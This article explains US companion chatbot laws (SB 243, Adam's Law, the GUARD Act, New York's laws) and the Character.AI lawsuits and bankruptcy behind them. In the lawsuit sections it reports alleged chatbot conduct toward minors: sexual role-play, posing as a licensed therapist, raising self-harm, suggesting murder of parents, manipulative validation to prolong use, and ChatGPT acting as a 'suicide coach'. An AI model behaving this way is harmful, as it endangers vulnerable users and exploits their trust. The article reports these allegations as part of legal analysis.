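# Companion chatbot laws prompted by the Character.AI cases: California's SB 243 and the federal GUARD Act

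## The Character.AI cases and how they reached lawmakers

Companion chatbot laws regulate AI systems that act as a friend, partner or confidant to their users. American legislators began passing them in 2025, after several families sued Character.AI, a California company, over the deaths and injuries of children who used its chatbots. The two main measures in the debate are California's SB 243 and the federal GUARD Act. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires disclosures and suicide-prevention procedures. The GUARD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar anyone under 18 from AI companions. The lawsuits that prompted these measures never reached a verdict. Character.AI settled the main ones in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October.

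### What Character.AI offered

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Users invent characters with distinct personalities and publish them for other people to talk to, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. A large language model, the kind of program that also runs ChatGPT, writes the characters' replies.

*SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a later bill, quotes an NPR report that users had made millions of companion chatbots. Some imitated parents, girlfriends or therapists, and others represented ideas such as "unrequited love" or "the goth". Many of the characters came from games, anime and pop culture. The services became popular with preteens and teenagers, and the companies presented the bots as a source of emotional support. The committee acknowledges that such chatbots can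 ease loneliness or improve a user's social skills.

Role-play makes a chatbot harder to keep safe than a homework helper. A character that stays in role is doing what the user asked for, and this is usually harmless fiction. But staying in role is the wrong response if a lonely teenager tells the character that he wants to die, so the software has to distinguish between the two situations.

### Legal terms

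California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship across many conversations. The operator is whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state, so the legal duties fall on the company that runs the platform, not on hobbyists who create characters.

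Age assurance covers every method of establishing how old a user is, from a signal that a phone's operating system sends to an app to an estimate from a face scan. Age verification is the strictest form and requires proof, such as a government identity document. A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a statute without waiting for a public prosecutor. Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It matters here because the states acted first, and Congress could either add to their rules or nullify them.

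### The lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accuses of knowingly helping to develop the technology. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) described herself as the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide.

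Garcia alleges that chatbots drew her son into sexual role-play and that his companion chatbot posed as a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she says, nothing on the platform directed him to a person who could help or alerted an adult. More broadly, she argues that the company gave its bots human mannerisms and a long memory, and had them constantly validate users' feelings, so that children would keep talking.

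Families in Texas sued Character.AI in December 2024. One of the children was J.F., a 17-year-old with autism. According to a Washington Post account that the California Senate Judiciary Committee reprints, within six months he began to harm himself, lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his family. His mother found screenshots of his chats on his phone. One bot had brought up self-harm as a way of coping with sadness. When J.F. complained that his parents limited his screen time, another replied that "they didn't deserve to have kids", and one suggested that murder could be an acceptable response.

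Juliana Peralta, of Colorado, began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). Her family was among those that filed another round of lawsuits in September 2025.

No judge or jury found that Character.AI's chatbots caused any of these deaths or injuries. Saved chats, which J.F.'s mother had, can show what a bot wrote. It is much harder to prove that the bot caused harm, since a teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and the same chat log would be consistent with either explanation.

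### The May 2025 ruling

Character.AI, its founders and Google asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, denied most of that request in a May 2025 order, which Garcia attached to her testimony. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true and decides only whether they support a plausible legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what the chatbots did to Sewell.

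The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because the chatbots' output is speech and users have a right to receive it. Conway first held that the company could assert its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy its beer, and she thought Character.AI was in a similar position.

Conway then asked whether the output was speech. The defendants argued that because courts protect video games and the way social media companies select posts, they should also protect a conversation with a fictional character. Conway answered that the decision depends on how the new medium resembles the old ones. Video games earned protection because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. The defendants, she wrote, had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language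 model) are speech. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners hand its content decisions to an AI tool.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output is speech, but she did not rule that it isn't. The developers' lawyers had warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a news report carried by the Free Speech Center. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory. That seems harsh for a discussion of about eight pages, but the analysis does have a gap. Conway let the company assert its users' rights as listeners, then looked for a human speaker who had chosen the message. If the right belongs to the listener, it is not obvious why the lack of a human speaker should defeat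 it.

Another part of the order bears more directly on legislation. Strict product liability (responsibility for a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless) applies only to products, and the defendants said that Character.AI is a service. Conway separated the app from its content. Courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products, so Garcia could not use product liability to attack what the characters expressed. She could use it against defects in the app, and she had listed several:

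- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It had no adequate means of reporting problems.
- Its characters had human mannerisms.
- Users could not shut out indecent content.

A legislature can require companies to change features like these without dictating what ideas a chatbot may convey, and lawmakers later regulated some of these features.

Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and removed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the suit. She allowed the other claims to proceed, including the one against Google as a component supplier. MLex, a legal news service, expected the speech question to return at summary judgment, when a judge decides from the evidence whether the case needs a trial.

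Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026. The agreements covered multiple suits over self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). They left undecided whether the companies were liable and how the First Amendment applies to chatbot output. Any company that challenges a companion chatbot law in court is likely to raise the First Amendment question again.

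### From the courtroom to the legislatures

The cases influenced lawmakers long before the parties settled. Garcia supported SB 243, California state senator Steve Padilla's bill, and on 16 September 2025 she was one of the bereaved parents who testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing chaired by Hawley. Some of the measures she asked for resemble those in later bills: age assurance, safety testing, crisis protocols (an operator's procedures for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring users at risk to a crisis service), and a ban on "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children.

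She also asked Congress to protect state product liability and consumer protection law from federal preemption. Her own claims rested on Florida law, and a federal statute that displaced it could have ended them. Her experience in the litigation also led her to ask that parents have access to their children's data. She testified that Character Technologies had claimed her son's last messages as confidential trade secrets, so her lawyers had reviewed them but she had not been allowed to.

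The same month, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into several AI companies and the risks to children who use chatbots as companions (Nguyễn, *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October. On 28 October, six weeks after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act at a press conference attended by parents. Senator Josh Hawley's office stated in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) that the parents' children had killed or harmed themselves "at the direct prompting of AI chatbots". The families had alleged this, but no court had found it to be true.

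Two events in August 2025 also drew lawmakers' attention to companies other than Character.AI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that year, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT went from helping their son with homework to acting as his "suicide coach", and that in his last weeks he used it as a substitute for human company. Reuters also reported that leaked internal guidelines at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Garcia's phrase at the hearing evidently came from these guidelines.

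These events probably did as much as the Character.AI suits to get the laws passed. California legislators were already working on SB 243 before August, so the events don't explain the bill's origin, but they made the problem look larger. Until then, a legislator could blame the deaths on one start-up with a risky role-play product. Raine's parents were suing over a general-purpose assistant with an enormous audience, and the Meta guidelines showed that a large company had permitted in writing what parents had taken for a malfunction. The Raine case also made it harder for drafters to decide what the laws should cover, because a law limited to apps sold as companions would miss the chatbot he was using.

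### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which let it keep operating while it looked for a buyer under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if it received no workable bid. CBS News, in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, linked the filing to the families' lawsuits. The lawsuits must have contributed, but the company did not say how much each of the three kinds of trouble had cost it.

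The company's assets included its users' conversations. It had closed open-ended chat to minors in 2025 but still held their accounts and old chats. On 14 November 2026 it chose an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the bid was $10 million in cash plus certain liabilities, and that the draft agreement did not limit how the buyer could use or resell the data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge would approve the bid only if the backer was disclosed. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

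Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), counted more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million held by registered minors. The assets also included IP addresses, location-related metadata and the risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. The attorneys general argued that Character.AI had promised not to sell personal data and that state law barred the sale, especially of sensitive chats and chats that users had written as minors. They also argued that nobody may take over the platform without the safeguards that the new companion chatbot laws require, which would mean that an operator's duties pass to whoever buys the business.

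The auction took place at the start of December. According to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney will pay $20 million for certain other assets, including a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the service running and will receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts of users under 18 or the data associated with them.

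That concession only partly addresses the attorneys general's objections. They had also objected to the sale of chats that users wrote as minors, and a user who wrote at 15 and is now 19 no longer has an under-18 account. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers children who gave a false birth date when they signed up. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to close them around the end of that month if the court approves.

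## What California's SB 243 requires and how it changed in the legislature

The attorneys general who objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale wanted any buyer to take on an operator's legal duties. In California, most of those duties come from SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as sections 22601 to 22606 of the Business and Professions Code. Most disputes about the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), concern a few terms, such as "capable", "knows" and "injury in fact".

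### Which chatbots the law covers

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, regardless of what the company built it for or how it advertises it. The system must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law firm ZwillGen concluded in *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025) that the law probably covers any language model that a user can prompt into acting human over several exchanges, which would include ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

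The law excludes three kinds of product:

- bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- video-game bots that can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response

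None of these fits a general assistant. Many people use ChatGPT for work, but they don't use it only for work.

TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Meta, called the definition too broad and asked whether a model that runs a mock job interview is meeting a social need. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Companion chatbots* (2025), replied that social needs are needs for belonging, which people usually meet through friends, partners and family, so a mock interview would not normally count. That answers the example but does little for TechNet's members, because the same model can also play a romantic partner. The committee wanted general assistants covered anyway, and cited a New York Times profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after telling it to act like a neglectful boyfriend.

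After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, Senator Steve Padilla wrote to his fellow legislators that the bill had to keep covering general-purpose models. His letter (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025) cited OpenAI's figure that more than nine million Californians use ChatGPT every week. Given this history, a court would probably hold that SB 243 applies to ChatGPT.

### The duties

| Duty | When it applies |
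|---|---|
| Give clear notice that the chatbot is artificial | A reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human |
| Maintain a crisis protocol and publish its details | Always, as a condition of letting the chatbot engage with users |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Always, wherever users reach the platform |
| Disclose that the user is interacting with AI | The operator knows the user is a minor |
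| Remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | The operator knows the user is a minor, and the interaction is continuing |
| Take reasonable measures against certain sexual content | The operator knows the user is a minor |
| Report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | From 1 July 2027 |

The crisis protocol is the strictest of these duties, since an operator without one may not run a companion chatbot in California. The protocol must aim to stop the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and it must refer users who express such thoughts to a hotline or similar service. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, quotes Garcia, who testified for the bill, as saying when Newsom signed it that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide.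 But the text requires only a protocol, so an operator whose sound protocol fails once may still have complied.

The sexual-content rule is also narrow, covering only visual material and a chatbot "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. Written erotic role-play, which Garcia alleges her son was drawn into, seems to fall outside the rule unless the chatbot tells the minor to engage in such conduct.

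All three duties towards minors depend on what the operator "knows", and SB 243 does not require operators to ask users their age. Child-safety groups complained that companies could claim not to know (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). Their complaint was reasonable, because an operator that avoids finding out users' ages has fewer duties than one that checks.

Another law signed the same day, AB 1043, partly closes the gap. It requires operating systems and app stores to collect users' ages and send apps an age range. ZwillGen expects that signal to trigger SB 243's duties towards minors. A developer with its own clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong must rely on that information instead. But AB 1043 may not cover people who open a chatbot in a web browser.

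Compliance also poses a risk to users' privacy. To spot suicidal users, operators may have to analyse and store sensitive conversations, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Such records can become assets in a bankruptcy, as risk scores for flagged users did in Character.AI's.

When Newsom signed the bill, a Character.AI spokesperson said the company was willing to work with lawmakers and would comply with laws like SB 243, according to All Global News' *California Regulates AI Companion Chatbots*. The company also pointed to a disclaimer that all its chats are AI-generated and fictional. The disclaimer helps with the first duty in the table and with disclosure to minors, but it does not serve as a break reminder or a crisis protocol.

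### Seven hours without a reminder

Suppose an operator knows that a user is 17, and the user chats with a character for seven hours without stopping. The app tells him at the start that he is talking to AI but shows him no further notices.

The operator met its duty to disclose through the opening message. It breached the reminder duty, because one reminder was due by the end of the third hour and another by the end of the sixth. The general notice duty would apply only if a reasonable person would have taken the character for a human.

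An injured user can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The statute does not explain how to count violations:

- If the whole session is one violation, the minimum is $1,000.
- If each missed reminder is a violation, it is $2,000.
- If each reminder counts twice, because it should have carried two messages (take a break, and this is not a human), it is $4,000. This reading seems strained.

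Thirty such days would bring the minimum to between $30,000 and $120,000. The statute also does not define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether a 20-minute dinner break would restart the timer.

To sue under SB 243, a teenager must have suffered "injury in fact" as a result of the violation. ZwillGen infers from the $1,000 minimum that he need not prove a financial loss, but a missing break reminder is not obviously an injury. A court might accept that losing a legally required warning is enough, or it might require evidence that he suffered lost sleep, distress or self-harm and that a reminder would have made him stop using the chatbot. The second approach would raise the same problem of causation as the Character.AI lawsuits.

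TechNet objected that companies would be liable for trivial faults, such as a glitch that stops one notice from appearing. The injury requirement weakens this objection, since nobody can sue over a glitch that causes no harm. TechNet also wanted only the state attorney general to enforce the law, but SB 243 relies on private suits and has no civil penalties, as the Daily Journal explained in *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*. California's 2018 bot disclosure law had no private right of action, so the one in SB 243 quickly drew lawyers' attention. The National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) told readers it was "time to wake up".

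Families kept suing Character.AI after the law took effect. The law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a suit in August alleging that the chatbots caused addiction, depression, self-harm and other injuries. A plaintiff who wanted to add an SB 243 claim would have to identify a duty that the company breached after 1 January 2026 and link the injury to that breach. A product liability claim, which Judge Conway allowed Garcia to pursue, may be easier, and section 22606 does not rule it out.

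### What the legislature cut

For most of 2025, SB 243 was stronger than the version that became law. The table compares the enacted law with the versions that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April (*Companion chatbots*, 2025) and the Assembly privacy committee considered in July.

| Subject | April and July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more | No rule |
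| AI notices | For all users, at the start and every three hours | For users who would be misled; three-hour reminders only for known minors |
| Outside audits | Regular third-party audits | None |
| Figures in annual reports | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to a crisis service |
| Exclusions | Customer-service bots | Also other business bots, limited game bots and speakers |
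| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures for known minors |

The engagement rule targeted tactics such as unprompted "I miss you" messages to users who had stopped responding. Padilla's letter of 27 August still described it as part of the bill, but the final amendments of 4 September removed it, along with the audits and most of the notices. Newsom's office was involved in those amendments, according to two people who spoke to Lima-Strong (2025) for *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*.

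The change to the reports has had less attention than the loss of the audits, but it may matter as much. Reports under the earlier versions of the bill would have shown how often chatbots brought up suicide themselves. J.F.'s family alleges that a chatbot did something similar with self-harm. A count of referrals is much harder to interpret. If it doubles, more users may be in distress, the operator may have improved its detection, or its filter may be reacting to harmless text such as song lyrics. The law still requires operators to measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods", which it does not define, but they do not have to report the measurements.

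### Whether reminders and referrals help

The committees' analyses of SB 243 cite no trial showing that either measure prevents harm, and the Assembly privacy committee gave a reason to doubt that the reminders would. TechNet argued that users are much less likely to be confused about whether a general-purpose model is a bot. The committee replied that the bill was "not about tricking users into thinking a chatbot is human" but about emotionally intense relationships that could do harm. That was a good answer in July, when the bill also restricted tactics that deepen those relationships. The legislature later dropped that restriction, so the bill mostly just required reminding users that the chatbot is not human, which many of them already know.

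Some users do forget that they are talking to a machine. The committee describes a Belgian man who came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person before he took his own life. A reminder that it wasn't might at least have been relevant to him. The woman in love with ChatGPT had set up the role-play herself, so she would have learned nothing new from a reminder.

The most telling evidence on referrals comes from OpenAI, which said after the Raine suit that ChatGPT already directed people to crisis helplines but that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions". Padilla's office quoted this statement in his letter. ChatGPT therefore had at least part of what SB 243 now requires when Adam Raine died. We cannot judge from one death whether referrals work in general, because people who called a hotline and recovered do not appear in lawsuits. But his death is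 a good reason to test crisis protocols on conversations that last for hours, which the law does not require.

An overcautious protocol could also do harm. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, 3% of whom said it had stopped them thinking about suicide for a time. The share is small and self-reported, but those users might be worse off if the chatbot gave them a phone number and ended the conversation. According to the July analysis, protocols were expected to interrupt the chat immediately. The enacted text requires a referral but does not require the chat to stop.

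### Votes and changing sides

The Senate first passed SB 243 by 28 votes to 5 in June 2025. The Assembly passed an amended version by 59 to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 33 to 3. By then, some former opponents supported the bill and several early supporters no longer did.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had supported the bill in April. It withdrew days before the final votes, as did the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. The pediatricians warned that without the audits and other lost protections the law could become "an empty gesture". In a letter to Padilla, Haworth (2025), the director of Tech Oversight California, gave four reasons for withdrawing:

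- The amendments weakened the notices and sexual-content rules and made protection depend on knowledge of a user's age.
- They exempted video games and smart speakers.
- They removed the audits.
- They delayed reporting until July 2027.

The complaint about exemptions is the weakest, because a game character or smart speaker that can act as a companion is not exempt. Her points about audits and knowledge are much stronger. Without an audit, an outsider can read an operator's published protocol but has no routine way to check whether the operator follows it.

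The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, went from opposing SB 243 to supporting it. CalMatters quoted the group as saying the amended bill would protect children without "an overbroad ban on AI products". TechNet still had concerns.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill on free-speech grounds (Senate Rules Committee, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). It argued that the crisis-protocol rule regulates speech by its content, so a court should uphold it only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The group accepted that preventing suicide is probably such an interest but thought the rule too vague, since nobody can tell which protocol would be sufficient. It also called the suitability warning overbroad. The warning looks easier to defend, because courts are generally more lenient toward required commercial disclosures.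 The protocol rule is more vulnerable to challenge, although a court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech at all, a question Conway left open.

Padilla's defence was mainly practical. He told Lima-Strong that he would have liked the strongest possible protections, but a bill protects nobody until the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. He also wanted something in force by January. Newsom vetoed a stronger bill a month later, which supported Padilla's political judgement. Padilla soon moved closer to his critics' position on what the law should require. His 2026 bill, SB 300, proposed to change the knowledge threshold and to stop chatbots from exposing minors to sexually explicit material of any kind. He said it was not good enough for companies to claim that they had made reasonable efforts. The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to 0, according to his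 office.

### AB 1064 and the veto

The stronger bill was AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the list covered:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
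- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety
- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards

SB 243 requires operators to have certain measures in place, while AB 1064 would have required them to judge in advance what their chatbots might do. That is difficult with a language model, because teenagers can enter any prompt they like and even a well-trained model sometimes fails. An operator that knows this would struggle to argue that the next failure was unforeseeable.

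The bill passed by 31 to 6 in the Senate and 60 to 8 in the Assembly's final vote. The main opponents were trade groups, including TechNet and CCIA, and a start-up coalition led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Lima-Strong did not name Character.AI among the opponents. CCIA's coalition argued that companies could comply only by shutting out minors. It asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real, since a kind answer would put the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy. It also said that ordinary weight-loss advice could encourage a user's undisclosed eating disorder.

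Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243. He wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill would still have allowed educational tools.

The objection is persuasive about the "foreseeably capable" test, and the clause on validation would have been especially hard to apply. But the prediction of a total ban does not account for the bill's definition of a companion chatbot, which was narrower than SB 243's. It covered only systems that remembered personal details, asked unprompted questions about emotions and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have offered teenagers a version without the emotional questions, and the test would not have applied. Newsom did not consider that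 option in his veto message.

Common Sense Media, in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The lobbying reports that Lima-Strong reviewed show that four industry groups spent about $500,000 on many bills in the first half of 2025. The reports do not cover the summer, when lobbying probably peaked.

Newsom promised to work on a new bill for children that would build on SB 243. On 10 September 2026 he signed Adam's Law, which substantially expands California's protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

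## State laws since SB 243: Adam's Law, New York and other states

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, restores much of what California's legislature cut from SB 243, including the audits and the limits on tactics that keep users talking. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote it. They began the year with two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed both unless amended, in *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026). SB 1119 became Adam's Law. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July.

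### Checking ages

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to determine each user's age or to protect every user as a minor, so they can no longer avoid duties by not asking users their age, as they could under SB 243.

In an app, the user's age comes from a signal that AB 1043 requires operating systems and app stores to send. The signal places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A web browser may not send a signal, in which case the operator must apply the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which is whether it has "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would accept facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement of their age.

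Few operators are likely to protect everyone, because the law's default time limits would apply to adults too. The operator could lift them only if it actually knew that a user was an adult, so an adult who wanted to chat for more than an hour would have to prove their age.

The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objects to age checks. Discussing a Hawaii bill in Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, its vice president Koustubh Bagchi said that nobody can verify that a user is a minor without invading their privacy. That overstates the problem for apps in California, where the operator receives only an age bracket. His objection is fairer for chatbots used in a browser, if users have to scan their face or upload an identity document. The age bracket can also be wrong, because a child who borrows a parent's phone will look like an adult.

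### Duties towards minors

An operator that admits minors must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. It must publish a general child safety policy but need not publish the assessment.

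Every minor's account starts with these settings:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A session can last no more than one hour.
- The minor can spend no more than two hours a day on the operator's companion chatbots.

Only a parent with a linked account can change them. Parental controls must also let a parent block a child under 16 entirely. Users aged 16 and 17 may reopen saved conversations, as long as the operator does not use them to build a lasting profile.

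Under these defaults, after one hour the app would stop the 17-year-old who chatted for seven hours without a reminder. The law does not specify how long he must wait before starting again, but he would reach the daily limit after a second hour. He could then switch to another company's chatbot, because the limit applies to each operator separately.

Under the crisis protocol, the operator must refer minors at risk to a suitable service. If it determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must alert a linked parent, give the minor a direct connection to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or both. Padilla's office says the law requires operators to notify a parent, but the text lets them choose the crisis line instead. Some flexibility makes sense because a parent may be the source of the danger, and the law rules out alerts that would risk serious harm to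 the child.

Once the operator knows that a minor has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Parents can still request a child's data under California's existing privacy statute, but the law does not specify whether a request overrides a trade-secret claim like the one Garcia faced.

Adam's Law also bars operators from selling personal information collected from minors through a companion chatbot. That ban takes effect in July 2027, too late to apply to the Character.AI sale.

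### Barred behaviour

Operators must take "reasonable measures" to keep their chatbots from doing any of 14 things with a minor. The list includes:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others
- trying to diagnose or treat the user, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device
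- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the user needs to return often
- encouraging the user to rely on it for emotional support
- praising the user excessively
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- encouraging the user to hide their use or get around parental controls

Much of this addresses what Garcia and the other families allege. Adam's Law covers both simulated romance and obscene text, so it applies to the written role-play that SB 243 seems to miss.

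AB 1064 had a similar list, but its "not foreseeably capable" test was much harder to meet than "reasonable measures." An operator that tests its chatbot and filters its output may comply even if the chatbot sometimes fails. A disturbing chat log therefore won't be enough for families to win a case, because they will also have to show that the operator's precautions were inadequate.

### A gap in early 2027

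Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors (disclosure, reminders and limits on sexual content). The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027. The sections replacing those duties start on 1 July.

If courts read the dates literally, California will have neither set of rules for six months. Operators will have to determine ages from January but will have fewer duties to the minors they identify than they do now. The crisis protocol, the warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and the notice for users who would otherwise be misled will remain.

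The gap looks like a drafting mistake, and it may not matter much in practice. Laws in New York and Colorado take effect on 1 January, and a company that has to protect minors there has little reason to remove existing reminders in California. But a family whose child was harmed during those six months could not sue over it under the deleted provisions.

### The incentive to exclude minors

For most purposes, Adam's Law counts a company as an operator only if it allows minors to use the chatbot after determining their ages. A company that excludes minors mainly has to check ages and publish a general description of how it does so. The risk assessments, default settings, list of barred behaviour and audits do not apply to such a company.

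The exemption makes some sense, since parental controls are no use on a service without children. But it gives companies a cheap alternative to building a safer product for teenagers, which is close to the outcome Newsom feared when he vetoed AB 1064. If a 15-year-old gets past an age check that meets the legal standard, the company apparently does not owe him the other protections. A prosecutor could still sue over an inadequate check.

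### Audits and penalties

Independent auditors will check whether operators follow the law. Operators must have their first audit by 1 January 2029, or before release if their chatbot first becomes public after that date, and then another every two years. They need an earlier audit if they make a substantial change that increases the risk to children. The attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause. The public sees only a high-level summary.

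Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. A small start-up may struggle to pay for an audit, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its chatbots are. The exemption almost certainly covers companies the size of Character.AI, whose platform sold for a little over $32 million. Character.AI's chatbots prompted these laws, yet the company would probably have gone unaudited for five years.

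Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Suppose an operator leaves push notifications on for 2,000 minors:

- If it was negligent, the maximum penalty is 2,000 × $5,000 = $10 million.
- If it acted intentionally, the maximum is 2,000 × $15,000 = $30 million.

Leaving memory on as well would presumably be a second violation and double both figures. These are upper limits, and a court could impose much less.

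Families can sue only if the child suffered actual harm, and only over certain violations, mainly of the rules on crisis protocols, default settings and barred behaviour. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Unlike SB 243, the law sets no minimum award. A teenager who can prove only a minor injury from missing reminders may therefore have a better claim under SB 243 today than he will under the newer law, even though the newer law is stronger.

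### New York's two laws

New York's first companion chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to AlgeriaTech, almost two months before California's SB 243. It requires operators to tell all users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a far stricter law on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). State senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*). Hochul said at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

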